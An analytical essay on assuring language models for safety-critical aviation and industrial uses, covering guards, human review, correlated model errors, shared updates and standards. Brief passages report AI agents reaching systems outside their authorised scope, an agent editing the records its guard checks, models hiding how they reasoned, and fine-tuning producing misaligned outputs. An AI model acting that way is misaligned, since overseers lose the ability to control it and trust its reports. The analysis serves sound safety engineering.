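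The airline could similarly use a second language model to flag doubtful drafts before they reached an ordinary program with fixed rules. It would claim no safety credit for the second model, because it might make the same mistakes as the first. The airline could also track how many drafts the program rejects each week. Bloomfield and Rushby call such measures safety performance indicators. A sudden rise after an update would show the airline that the new version behaved differently, perhaps before a bad draft got through.

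### Run-time assurance in aircraft

ASTM International's standard F3269 describes a way to guard aircraft functions called run-time assurance, in which the system checks behaviour during operation as well as before it. A complex function that nobody has fully assured flies the aircraft while a monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to leave a safe region. If it is, a switch transfers control to a simpler recovery function. Developers concentrate their assurance on the monitor, the switch and the recovery function. The standard's 2017 edition covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition extended it to aircraft systems more generally.

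The best-known working example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which predates the standard and monitors a human pilot. The US Air Force began using it on F-16 fighters in 2014. The system compares the airplane's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the pilot leaves barely enough room to recover, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The designers' first priority was to do no harm, followed by not impeding the pilot and then preventing collisions. That order makes sense for a fighter because its pilots often fly low on purpose.

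In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 went into a supersonic dive. The airplane's automatic ground collision avoidance system began pulling it up while he was still unconscious, and he survived. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

The system does not depend on why the pilot has stopped flying safely. It could guard a neural network in the same way, because its map of the ground is equally accurate whoever or whatever is flying. These results support using such a guard on a component that nobody can fully predict, provided the danger is as easy to define as hitting the ground.

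### The guard inherits the criticality

If a harmful output reaches somebody only when the model is wrong and the guard misses the error, then:

P(harmful output) = P(model is wrong) × P(guard misses the error, given that the model is wrong).

Engineers who take no credit for the model set the first factor to 1, which treats the model as certain to fail. If they can accept only one harmful output in a billion, the guard must miss no more than one error in a billion. Military safety engineers traditionally make the same assumption about software that has no supporting evidence.

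Engineers could give the model some credit for its own reliability. If they can show that it is wrong only once in 1,000 times, the guard can miss one in a million of the model's errors. But the guard's miss rate has to hold for the cases the model gets wrong, and those may be the hardest cases for the guard too. Engineers cannot assume that the model and the guard fail independently, just as they could not for the 27 versions of one program that Knight and Leveson tested.

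Moving the criticality to the guard is still worthwhile if the guard is simple enough to assure. For the record-keeping agent, the airline could write a short program that accepts the entry "disc replaced" only if the stores have issued a disc with that serial number and two qualified people have signed for the work. Engineers could write requirements for this program, trace them to its code and test it to Level A. But the guard can check only that the records agree, so it would accept the entry even if the mechanic had put the new disc on a shelf and signed for the work.

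The guard also fails if the agent can change the records that the guard checks. An agent with access to the stores records could create the missing serial number, by mistake or otherwise. In 2026, AI agents reached systems outside their authorised scope, so engineers must assure a limit on access as carefully as any other guard. If the airline rates the agent as harmless because it can edit only cabin furnishing records, the software that enforces this restriction becomes Level A, and a permission setting in an ordinary office database would not be enough.

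A guard can also cause harm by raising false alarms. Suppose the model is wrong in one draft in 1,000, and the guard blocks 99 per cent of wrong drafts and 1 per cent of correct ones. Out of 100,000 drafts, it would block 99 wrong ones and 999 correct ones. About 91 per cent of its alarms would be false, and mechanics would soon look for ways to bypass it.

### Text with nothing to check it against

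Some of a language model's other outputs can be tested definitively, as a mathematical proof can. If the model proposes a maintenance schedule, an ordinary program can check that every airplane gets each inspection before the due date, however the model arrived at the schedule. Bloomfield and Rushby describe using a similar check when a language model turns an English description into a formal model. A verification tool analyses the language model's attempt and returns an error report, and the language model tries again until the tool finds no errors.

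Advice can rarely be checked this way. A program can confirm that a troubleshooting draft quotes the right torque from the manual, but not that the mechanic should be working on that valve. To check the diagnosis, a guard would have to diagnose the fault itself. If the program that compares the engine-fire adviser with the fire detectors can reliably determine which engine is on fire, the crew could use that program directly and would not need the model to answer that question. The model could still help by explaining the next steps, but then the guard would have to check those too.

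In their 2025 position paper, Bloomfield and Rushby accept that checking a system built mainly from a language model will probably involve more AI. They want any AI-based checker to be different from the system it monitors and demonstrably more reliable. This is a reasonable research aim, but a checker that understands open-ended advice is likely to be another general-purpose model, which would also need to be assured.

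Engineers can sometimes change the task to make a guard possible. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a driverless shuttle bus could have its own track, so it would not need AI to recognise other traffic. The airline could have the model choose among approved procedures instead of writing free text. The model could still choose the wrong procedure, just as it could choose the wrong part number from the approved list, and the airline would lose some of the flexibility that made a language model attractive.

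### People as guards

When no program can check the output, designers usually ask a person to do it. Braband and Schäbe say that an assistance system normally needs no safety integrity level if a human can always override it. But the person also has to notice when the system is wrong.

The military standard ranks procedures and training as the least effective way to reduce a risk, below design changes, engineered safeguards and warning devices. It advises against relying on procedures and training alone for catastrophic and critical hazards. A usage policy is weaker still, because it may come without any training.

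In January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737 lost part of a fan blade in its left engine, and smoke entered the cabin. On the older 737s the pilots had flown, smoke like that would have pointed to the right engine, so they shut down the right one. Several instruments correctly indicated the left engine, as did passengers and cabin crew. The pilots kept to their first explanation, the damaged engine later failed, and 47 people died near Kegworth. No AI was involved, but the crew had the kind of independent warnings that an assessor might count as protection against an AI model's wrong advice about an engine fire. A model that also named the right engine would have made it even harder for the pilots to change their minds.

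Trained professionals also miss errors in a language model's advice even when they have more time. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice for three cases. The doctors with sound advice scored about 85 per cent for diagnostic accuracy, and those with the flawed advice scored about 73 per cent.

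The trial was small, and written cases lack the clues that a real patient provides. It also compared flawed advice with sound advice, so it cannot show how the doctors would have done without any. But the doctors could reject the model's advice, and they had the training that employers often propose as the remedy. An assessor who assumed that such reviewers would catch nearly every error would have been wrong.

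The airline's mechanics would have an advantage over those doctors because they could check each draft against an independent source, the approved manual. But errors would be so rare that boredom would make it hard to stay alert. If one draft in 1,000 is wrong, a mechanic who reads five a day for 220 days a year will see about one wrong draft a year.

The airline could measure how well the check works by planting wrong drafts and stepping in before anyone acted on them. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting false images of weapons into X-ray pictures. If mechanics caught all of 100 planted errors, the airline could be 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than about three in 100 errors of that kind. With one draft in 1,000 wrong, up to about three wrong drafts in 100,000 would get past them. That rate could be acceptable for faults in a reading light, but not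 for faults in the flight controls.

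## What happens to severity when many uses share one model?

The airline can measure how many wrong drafts its own mechanics miss, but it can't observe the other airlines, hospitals and warehouses whose staff rely on the same model, and its assessment doesn't cover them. Even if every customer classified its own use correctly, those classifications would understate the harm from one bad update that reached them all in the same hour.

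Aviation has a mild version of this problem. The FAA expects engineers to look for common causes of failure only within a single airplane. If 1,000 airplanes carry the same software mistake, the severity class still describes what happens to one of them. This is usually reasonable, because the mistake matters only under particular conditions, which 1,000 airplanes rarely meet at the same moment. But a supplier's update to a general-purpose model can change thousands of unrelated uses at once.

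### Ten thousand minor failures

Suppose 10,000 organisations use one model for office tasks such as booking hospital appointments, ordering aircraft parts and filling in customs forms. The assessor for each deployment classes a failure as minor because staff can do the work by hand with help from temporary workers. Each deployment has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in any week.

The table compares deployments that fail for separate reasons with deployments that all receive a weekly update from the supplier. One update in 1,000 is faulty and stops every tool.

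| | Separate causes | Shared update |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per week | 10 | 10 |
| What happens in most weeks | About 10 fail | None fail |
| If one deployment fails, how many others fail that week | About 10 | 9,999 |
| How often more than 100 fail in the same week | Practically never | About once in 19 years |

Failures that happen together can do more harm than the same number of separate failures. An assessor who multiplied the number of deployments by the probability of failure would miss this, because the average is the same in both cases and the calculation assumes that harm simply adds up. If there are only enough temporary workers to cover 100 deployments, everyone who needs help gets it when failures are separate, but 9,900 organisations get none when a faulty shared update disables 10,000 deployments at once. The hospital that classed its booking tool as minor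 had assumed that other organisations would be working normally.

In practice, some failures would be separate and others shared. If a tenth of each deployment's risk came from shared updates, about nine of the 10,000 deployments would still fail separately in an ordinary week, and all 10,000 would fail together about once in 190 years.

The example also assumes that the tools stop working. If the update instead makes the model misread dates, staff may keep using it, and the hospital may not discover the wrong appointments until patients fail to arrive.

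### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a small data file to Windows computers running its Falcon software, which monitors for attacks. The computers that loaded the file crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Microsoft attributes the much wider disruption to the number of CrowdStrike customers that run critical services. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites an estimate that the outage caused at least $2 billion in losses in the UK alone.

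*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used internet scans to look for disrupted services at American hospitals. It found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals with available data. Of 1,098 affected services, 239 dealt directly with patients' care, including fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. Of the services whose recovery was measured, more than half were back within six hours, but about 8 per cent took more than two days. The internet scans cannot show whether staff had a workaround or whether any patient was harmed, but they do show the same CrowdStrike file disrupting maternity monitors and staff rotas, which a hospital would normally assess separately.

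CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had been in Falcon since February. One part of the program expected 21 values, and another supplied only 20. The tests and the first four data files accepted anything for the 21st, so Falcon never tried to read it. One of the July updates required a specific value there, so Falcon read past the end of the list and Windows crashed.

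CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution applied to the data file, which CrowdStrike classed as configuration, not code. A model's supplier could leave the same gap if it tested new weights (the model's learned parameters) for months but changed a safety filter or the model's standing instructions for every customer overnight.

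### Do different models make different mistakes?

Customers could spread the risk by using models from different suppliers, since a faulty update from one supplier would not reach another's customers. This protects them fairly well against an outage but less well against wrong answers, because models from different suppliers often make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used thousands of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, it happened 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models,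 even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that more capable models make more similar errors, based on 130 models and comparing only those from different developers.

Newer models do not seem to have escaped the trend. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs. The models were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as *n* correlated ones:

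n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4.

So three models from three companies were equivalent to fewer than 1.5 independent judges. Adding weaker models made the errors more independent but the majority vote slightly less accurate. A group of 11 strong and weak models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three strong models alone.

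People's errors are also correlated, though apparently less than models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, more than twice the share Chen predicted from the pairwise correlations. Because the count is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. But no system that selects one of these models' answers, by voting or any other method, could have solved those 17 problems.

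Voting among models can be less accurate than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

Some of this agreement may come from flaws in the tests. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors on estimation questions, but notes that mistakes in the answer key would also make models appear to err together. Badly worded questions would have the same effect. An airline whose mechanics write ambiguous fault reports would still have a problem, because a second model might misread the reports in the same way as the first.

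Studies also disagree about how much changing supplier helps. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) finds that two highly capable models from different companies are more correlated than two weak ones from the same company. Kim and Chen both find that models from the same company are more correlated, though in Chen's tests the difference is small. A customer that wants a second opinion from another company's model should therefore first test whether the two models make different mistakes on its own work.

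### Algorithmic monoculture

"Algorithmic monoculture" means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term is an analogy with farming, where one disease can destroy everyone's harvest if all the farmers plant the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) argues that even without a sudden shock, employers who all adopt the same accurate screening tool can collectively make worse decisions than before, because they lose the benefit of separate opinions. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) extends the worry to general-purpose models, whose quirks could spread to almost every system built on them.

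Kim and colleagues tested the idea on real résumés and job descriptions. In their simulation, each firm picked a language model at random to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent, would have got none. Part of that gap is desirable, because firms filling the same job should agree about clearly unsuitable applicants.

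*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the danger has been exaggerated and that a quick comparison with agriculture proves little. It examines three objections to monoculture, about people whom every employer rejects, people's ability to understand and game the system, and the loss of varied information. It concludes that none is decisive against monoculture in general. This is a useful correction for hiring and lending, where a consistent, accurate algorithm may treat people better than a collection of poor ones. But those objections concern the quality of many separate decisions, while the problem for the 10,000 organisations is that they all need the same temporary workers on the same day.

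### Staged release, rollback and repair

The supplier in the example could send each update to 100 deployments first. If the update stopped the tools immediately, the supplier would notice and withdraw it, and there would be enough temporary workers for all 100. CrowdStrike adopted staged release for its data files after the outage and gave customers more control over when to install them. But CrowdStrike designed those files to respond quickly to new attacks, so customers who receive them last stay exposed for longer.

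Staging works less well for faults that are hard to see. Suppose an update doubles the rate of wrong answers from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. Telling these rates apart with about 95 per cent confidence would require checking roughly 16,000 answers, which would take eight days if the first 100 customers each checked 20 a day. A dormant fault can pass any number of stages, as the mismatch in Falcon did when CrowdStrike released that version in February.

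Rollback (returning to the previous version) was quick for CrowdStrike but slow for its customers. Tully and colleagues explain that crashed computers could not receive the repair over the internet, so somebody had to go to each machine. It took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of Falcon's Windows installations to be back online. A supplier that runs a model on its own servers can switch every customer back remotely, but it cannot take back answers people have already used. If the airline's agent has marked worn discs as replaced, restoring the previous model leaves those records wrong.

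Sharing also has an advantage, because one repair can reach everyone. On 28 November 2025, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls of A320-family aircraft. Industry sources told The National (2025) that about 6,000 jets, over half the global fleet, needed a fix, and that about two-thirds of them could return to an earlier version of the software. This took two to three hours per aircraft, according to The Nation Thailand's *Airbus Confirms A320 Fleet Fix Near Completion After Global Safety Scare*. On 1 December, Airbus said the "vast majority" had received the fix. If each of the 6,000 jets had carried different software, engineers would have learned little about the rest from an incident on one.

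Sharing may also make faulty updates rarer. If pooled testing and reports cut the chance of a faulty weekly update from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, the average across 10,000 deployments would fall from ten failures a week to one every ten weeks. The deployments would still all fail together, but only about once in 1,900 years. This benefit is less reliable for a language model than for an airliner, because retraining the model to correct one answer may alter others.

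### What a rating for the model would measure

Someone assessing a single use cannot see how many other uses depend on the same update, so somebody has to assess all the uses together. Bloomfield and Rushby say that developers must treat the way they distribute updates as a separate source of risk. They add that this source will use up part of the risk that society is willing to tolerate, which leaves less for everything else and makes the other parts of the system more critical.

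It makes more sense to give the supplier a separate rating, with duties such as staged release, advance notice and a tested rollback, than to raise the class of every use. If all 10,000 organisations moved from minor to major, each would have to meet 36 more objectives on DO-178C's scale, but they would still receive the same faulty update on the same day.

The rating would need to measure how much depends on one version of the model. The number of business users is already one factor in the EU's systemic-risk category, but a count can mislead. The CrowdStrike outage affected a small share of Windows machines, yet it did more damage than that share would suggest. The rating should probably give more weight to a thousand hospitals than to a million people who use the model for recipes.

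An assessment would also need to measure substitutability, or how easily customers could manage without the model. A second supplier helps only if it has enough spare capacity when thousands of customers switch at once. Its model also has to avoid the first model's mistakes, and assessors can't assume that it will.

Severity also depends on how many customers receive an update before anyone has seen it work, and on whether they can refuse it. An airline that runs its own copy of the model, for example, can refuse an update.

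These factors interact. Suppose a fifth of the 10,000 organisations cannot do the job by hand. If the supplier updates everyone at once, a faulty release leaves 2,000 stuck. If it starts with a representative 100 and notices the fault there, only about 20 are stuck. The weights are the same in both cases, so the rating would depend on the supplier's release practices and current customers as well as the model, and the supplier would have to revise it when any of these changed.

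When many uses depend on one model, that is a good reason to rate the model as a whole, but each use would still need its own criticality level. A model supplied only to one airline would have a low rating for reach, even if the airline used it to advise crews during engine fires.

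## Should such models be kept out of critical uses?

The engine-fire adviser needs Level A, and the airline has no way to produce the evidence that level requires. Some safety specialists think the airline should stop trying and use something simpler than a general-purpose model.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) makes this case at length. Dobbe was responding to the International AI Safety Report, in which 96 experts found that no current method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. He does not think better training of models will solve this. Following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, he treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the people who use it and the procedures they follow. In his view, a model cannot be safe in isolation, so he calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron.

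This alone proves little about language models, because a bolt cannot be safe in isolation either. The case against general-purpose models rests on what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Software has no physical limit like the strength of steel, which restricts what a mechanical engineer can build, so developers keep adding functions and patches until it is too complex for anyone to understand. In Leveson's view, the worst problems arise when nobody knows what a program should do, or even what it must never do. Dobbe regards generative AI as the extreme example. He adds that the companies that build these models work at a distance from the people who know the job, such as the airline's mechanics.

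Dobbe concludes that for many safety-critical uses it may be more logical to build simpler models, or other solutions that engineers can analyse. This leaves room for exceptions, and he also insists that a safe system can contain unreliable parts. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but airlines can use them safely because crews receive live measurements and train for sudden changes. By the same reasoning, an airline could use an unreliable language model wherever the surrounding system would catch its mistakes.

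The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object that such models have no defined scope. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their paper as arguing that nobody can design appropriate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. Most of the paper concerns the ideas behind artificial general intelligence, which Gebru and Torres trace to the eugenics movement, but the engineering argument does not depend on that history. Their abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, contrasts "undefined systems" with systems for specific applications, which engineers can evaluate by standard methods. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) similarly urges researchers to set more specific engineering goals.

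Gebru and Torres are right that a model with no chosen use is untestable, but their argument does not show that a defined use of it is untestable too. Khlaaf starts from the same problem and asks for a separate assessment of each use. The airline can test troubleshooting drafts on faults from its own aircraft. It cannot test everything else the model might do for a mechanic, so Gebru and Torres's objection is strongest where the airline cannot block those other uses.

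In December 2025, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, published a joint position, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*. They consider "black box" systems, whose decisions people cannot understand or trace, unsuitable on board aircraft, in safety systems, in air traffic control and in maintenance. They say that in flight, AI should only offer options, explain how it selected them and show how confident it is in each.

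Because the list includes maintenance, this position would rule out the troubleshooting drafts as well as the engine-fire adviser, even if mechanics check every draft. The airline could not avoid this restriction by asking the model to explain its answer, because the explanation may not match how the model reached that answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers added hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

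How much is lost by excluding a model depends on whether something simpler can do the job. A conventional program can read the fire detectors and identify which engine is on fire, so the airline loses little by keeping a language model out of that decision. For the troubleshooting drafts, a keyword search of the manual would miss faults that mechanics had described in unusual words, so excluding the model could mean finding some faults later.

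### What IEC 61508 recommends

The industrial standard IEC 61508 has long discouraged AI. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, cite two tables in its software part that list AI as not recommended at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 or above. The reasons are that AI may make it harder to understand, predict and test software, and to show that it is correct and free of design faults. Sovrano and Masetti say related standards for trains, process plants and machinery are equally strict.

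The row is narrower than they suggest. Its full name in the 2010 edition is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and it concerns software that uses AI to decide how to respond to faults while it is running. "Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban, because a developer can still use the technique after explaining why during safety planning and agreeing the reasons with the assessor. But few developers would choose to do that, so Sovrano and Masetti have a point when they say that the standard forbids AI in practice.

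They regret this because it can also keep out useful systems, such as those that detect anomalies in nuclear power stations or decide when to heat railway switches. They expected the EU's AI Act to lead to a revised or replacement standard by 2024.

The revision took longer. IEC (2026) closed voting on a third edition on 13 November 2026, but the 2010 edition was still current two days later. The new edition refers to three classes of AI technology. Developers can assure class I software under existing safety standards. Class II software does not fully fit those standards, but engineers can identify extra methods to fill the gaps. For class III, nobody has identified enough methods to do so.

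BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* has a draft scope that includes class I software, and class II if developers also follow ISO/IEC TS 22440, but not class III. That specification was still unfinished in April 2026, when ISO/IEC had just closed comments on a draft of the part that gives examples. IEC's list of the main changes to the software part of IEC 61508 does not mention the old row on AI.

A language model that writes free-form advice would probably be in class III. But the standard covers safety functions, such as an emergency shutdown, and an operator can use AI elsewhere in the plant. Standards Australia's *SA TR ISO/IEC 5469:2024* (2024) describes an arrangement in which AI controls the equipment and a conventional safety function guards it.

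*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (IET, 2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, allows AI in critical uses under certain conditions. It acknowledges that AI methods are very different from those that safety standards recommend. Under the guidance, developers should make up for this with "alternative safety arguments", and operators should use a system only in contexts where it has been validated.

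### What narrowing a model removes

The airline can adapt a general-purpose model to a single task before using it. It can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of that task, or distil it, which means training a smaller model to reproduce the original model's answers on that task. An assessor would then class the new model by its new function.

Suppose the airline has 200,000 old fault reports and knows which repair worked for each. It trains a small model to assign each report one of 300 fault codes. The airline can write requirements for this model, choose data that represent its fleet, and hold back some reports for testing. The model can output only fault codes, so it cannot produce instructions for making a poison. It is much like the network Daedalean trained to detect other aircraft, and engineers could assess it the same way.

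Most of this improvement comes from replacing free text with codes. A fine-tuned model that still writes free text keeps many of its old abilities, and may be less likely to refuse dangerous requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained chat models further on ordinary, harmless instructions. Llama 2's rate of harmful answers to dangerous requests rose from under 1 per cent to about 16 per cent.

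Training a model on a narrow task can also change its behaviour on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. When they asked it selected questions unrelated to code, about 20 per cent of its answers were hostile or harmful, including some that said AI should enslave humans. An airline would not choose such examples, but it could not assume that training a model on fault reports affects only how the model handles fault reports.

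Distillation can remove an ability more thoroughly than fine-tuning if the smaller model starts from scratch. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues trained small models to stop showing an ability, but further training could quickly bring it back. When they trained new networks on those models' outputs, the ability was much harder to recover.

A student model can pick up its teacher's preferences from unrelated data when both start as copies of the same model. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained another copy of the original model on those numbers alone. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student started from different models.

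Narrowing does not correct the large model's mistakes. If the large model confuses two valves, a small model trained on its answers will too. The small model may also do worse on faults too rare to appear in the airline's records, where broad knowledge would have helped most. EASA's limit of Level C would still apply, so narrowing would not make the engine-fire adviser acceptable.

### Licensing a model like a pilot

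People are general-purpose too, and their decisions can't be traced to lines of code. Aviation deals with this by licensing pilots for a role and, on airliners, for an aircraft type. European airlines then check their pilots in a simulator about every six months.

An authority could license one version of a model for one role on one aircraft type, and examine it again after every change. In some ways, this would be easier than examining a person. A pilot's check covers a few emergencies in a few hours, while testers can run a model through thousands. A fixed version of a model also does not get tired or forget its training.

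However, a pilot's licence shows that somebody has examined the pilot's competence, which is not the same as assigning a criticality level. Airlines still expect licensed pilots to make mistakes, so they put two in the cockpit so that one can catch what the other overlooks. A second copy of the same model would not provide this check, because it would make the same mistakes.

Pilots can also share faults, especially if they took the same course. In November 2001, the first officer of American Airlines Flight 587 made excessive rudder movements that broke off the airplane's tail fin, and 265 people died. US investigators found that parts of the airline's training programme had contributed. But pilots bring different experience to the same course, so one may still notice the other's mistake.

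Licensing also depends on what examiners know about people, for example that a pilot who handles an engine failure well in a simulator will normally handle a similar one in flight. It is much less safe to infer from a language model's test results how it will perform in use. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025), models given written medical scenarios identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. Members of the public who worked through the scenarios with the same models identified one in under 35 per cent of cases, no better than people who used whatever method they would normally use at home.

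GPT-4o and the other models in that trial are now old, and pilots know far more about engines than the public knows about medicine. But the result shows why an examiner should test the crew and the model together in realistic flight conditions.

An examiner would also have to consider emergencies that nobody thought to include. The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* says that independent pilots keep flights safe in unpredictable conditions. The association represents pilots, so it has a stake in the question, but *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?* in Communications of the ACM reports that computer scientists and human-factors experts have also warned about giving one pilot's job to AI.

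### Language models in aviation today

By mid-November 2026, no aviation authority was publicly known to have approved a general-purpose language model to fly aircraft or control air traffic, at any assurance level. Other kinds of AI are already in use. At an EASA conference, Christine Berg of the European Commission said that the transport industry was using AI to optimise traffic flows and improve predictive maintenance, neither of which requires a language model.

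Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expected no approvals before 2035 for AI that works jointly with people, or that acts by itself but lets people override it. AI that only assists people could come sooner. These categories come from a scale with three main levels, which measures a system's authority rather than its criticality. The engine-fire adviser would be at the lowest level because it only gives advice, but it would still need Level A.

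Airlines have begun by using such models for less critical work. In early 2025, Japan Airlines tried a small language model, Microsoft's Phi-4, to help cabin crew write handover reports. Fujitsu fine-tuned it on the airline's past reports, and it worked on a tablet without an internet connection. Japan Airlines had narrowed the model much as advocates of simpler systems recommend. The companies did not announce a criticality level. A report that left out a broken seat belt might affect safety, though a badly worded one about a spilled drink would not.

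Regulators use the technology too. In April 2025, the FAA said it was using "machine learning and language modeling" to search incident reports for signs of risk. In January 2026, ProPublica reported, citing a staff member, that the US Department of Transportation had used AI to draft an FAA rule. DO-178C does not apply to either use because neither involves airborne software. But a mistake in the draft that the department's reviewers missed could affect every airplane the rule covers.

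### Uses that a ban would not reach

A ban on general-purpose models in critical functions would not stop an outsider from using one to attack the airline's computers, and it would be hard to enforce among staff who have a chatbot on their phones. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). About two-thirds of employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and more than half admitted to hiding their use of it.

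The airline could offer its mechanics an approved tool instead, but they might then receive more dangerously wrong answers than under the ban. Suppose that under the ban, ten mechanics each secretly ask a public chatbot one question a week, and 2 per cent of the answers are dangerously wrong. They will receive one such answer about every five weeks. If the airline lifts the ban, 100 mechanics might each ask the approved tool ten questions a week. Even if only 0.1 per cent of its answers are dangerously wrong, the mechanics will receive about one a week. That is five times as many as under the ban, because the error rate is 20 times lower but the mechanics ask 100 times as many questions.

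The airline can require mechanics to check the approved tool's answers against the manual and audit whether they do. If nobody checks the answers mechanics get in secret, the approved tool is safer only if mechanics catch more than four in five of its dangerous errors.
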